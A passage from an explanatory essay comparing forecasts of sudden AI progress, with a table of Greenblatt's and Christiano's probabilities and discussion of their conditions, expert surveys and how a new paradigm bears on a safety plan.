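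A method that got 1,000 times more effective compute out of the same chips would break this assumption, unless researchers built it from many smaller improvements. A feedback loop that fits five years of research into one would be consistent with the assumption, because research effort would have grown too. A new paradigm could also weaken the plan because Shah and colleagues concentrate on precautions that developers can easily add to current training methods, and some of these might not work on a very different kind of AI.

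### The forecasts and their conditions

The best-known probabilities describe quite different events. Greenblatt's date from 2025 and Christiano's from the discussion that followed the 2021 debate.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | A paradigm shift or burst of progress in methods causes a jump worth at least two years of AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research | 10% |
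| Greenblatt | The same kind of jump, at any time before wildly superhuman AI | 20% |
| Greenblatt | A small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a better-resourced group builds powerful AI, and assuming that other groups are not deliberately holding back | 3% |
| Greenblatt | A big breakthrough over about a month leads to very powerful AI, starting from well below that level | 10% |
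| Greenblatt | Very powerful AI emerges when a method invented within the past year has made progress substantially faster, perhaps briefly | 40% |
| Christiano | World output doubles within one year before it has doubled over a four-year period | 30% |
| Christiano | Something like the more extreme scenario Yudkowsky imagines | 10–20% |
| *Foom & Doom 1* | The next paradigm goes from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, if AI needs a new paradigm | 0–2 years |

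Greenblatt's 20% includes the 10% above it, so half of the risk falls between the full automation of AI research and wildly superhuman AI. That period may be very short, which would make a jump much more likely in any month of it than in a month today. A jump must also be larger now to equal two years of progress. Greenblatt equated two years with a 400-fold gain in effective compute, but if the pace of progress has doubled since then, it takes a 160,000-fold gain.

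The 40% is mostly a forecast of faster progress and doesn't require a jump in level. Greenblatt felt quite uncertain about it.

The 3% is low partly because the event is narrowly defined. In two weeks, 32 H100s running at 30% of full speed perform about 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/26 of Greenblatt's estimate for a human lifetime. A team that trained its system from scratch in that time would need a method much more efficient than the brain. A system trained on a thousand chips over three months would not count, although most people would still call that sudden. Greenblatt would raise the estimate slightly in deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

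Christiano's 30% is a probability about the economy, not about somebody finding a much more efficient method. Davidson's simulations included no such discovery but still failed Christiano's test for a slow takeoff between 26% and 51% of the time. Christiano had meant the test to describe something faster than any historical precedent. A commenter pointed out that AI Impacts had found two similar accelerations in estimates of ancient economic output, around the time of the agricultural revolution. Christiano accepted the correction but remained somewhat skeptical of the data.

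Surveys of experts are less specific. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from the early 2010s in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level. The average was 19%, and the median among the most-cited AI researchers was 5%. Respondents were judging how fast AI would progress after reaching human level, whatever the cause, and they answered before the Transformer existed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who were divided over whether AI will set off an explosion of self-improvement.

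Expertise may not help much here. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI from before 2015. The experts contradicted one another, and the analysis found no evidence that they predicted better than non-experts.

Greenblatt's other estimates help show where Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree. If AI can fully automate AI research before 2035, Greenblatt gives a 65% chance that developers got there basically by scaling language models, which leaves 35% for something else. If all of the 10% chance of an early jump fell within that 35%, a new paradigm would bring a two-year jump a little under 30% of the time. This calculation is crude because the two estimates have different conditions and a jump could also come from better language models. It suggests that even if Greenblatt were persuaded that AI needs a new paradigm, Greenblatt would still think a jump unlikely, expecting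 most new paradigms to arrive in pieces.
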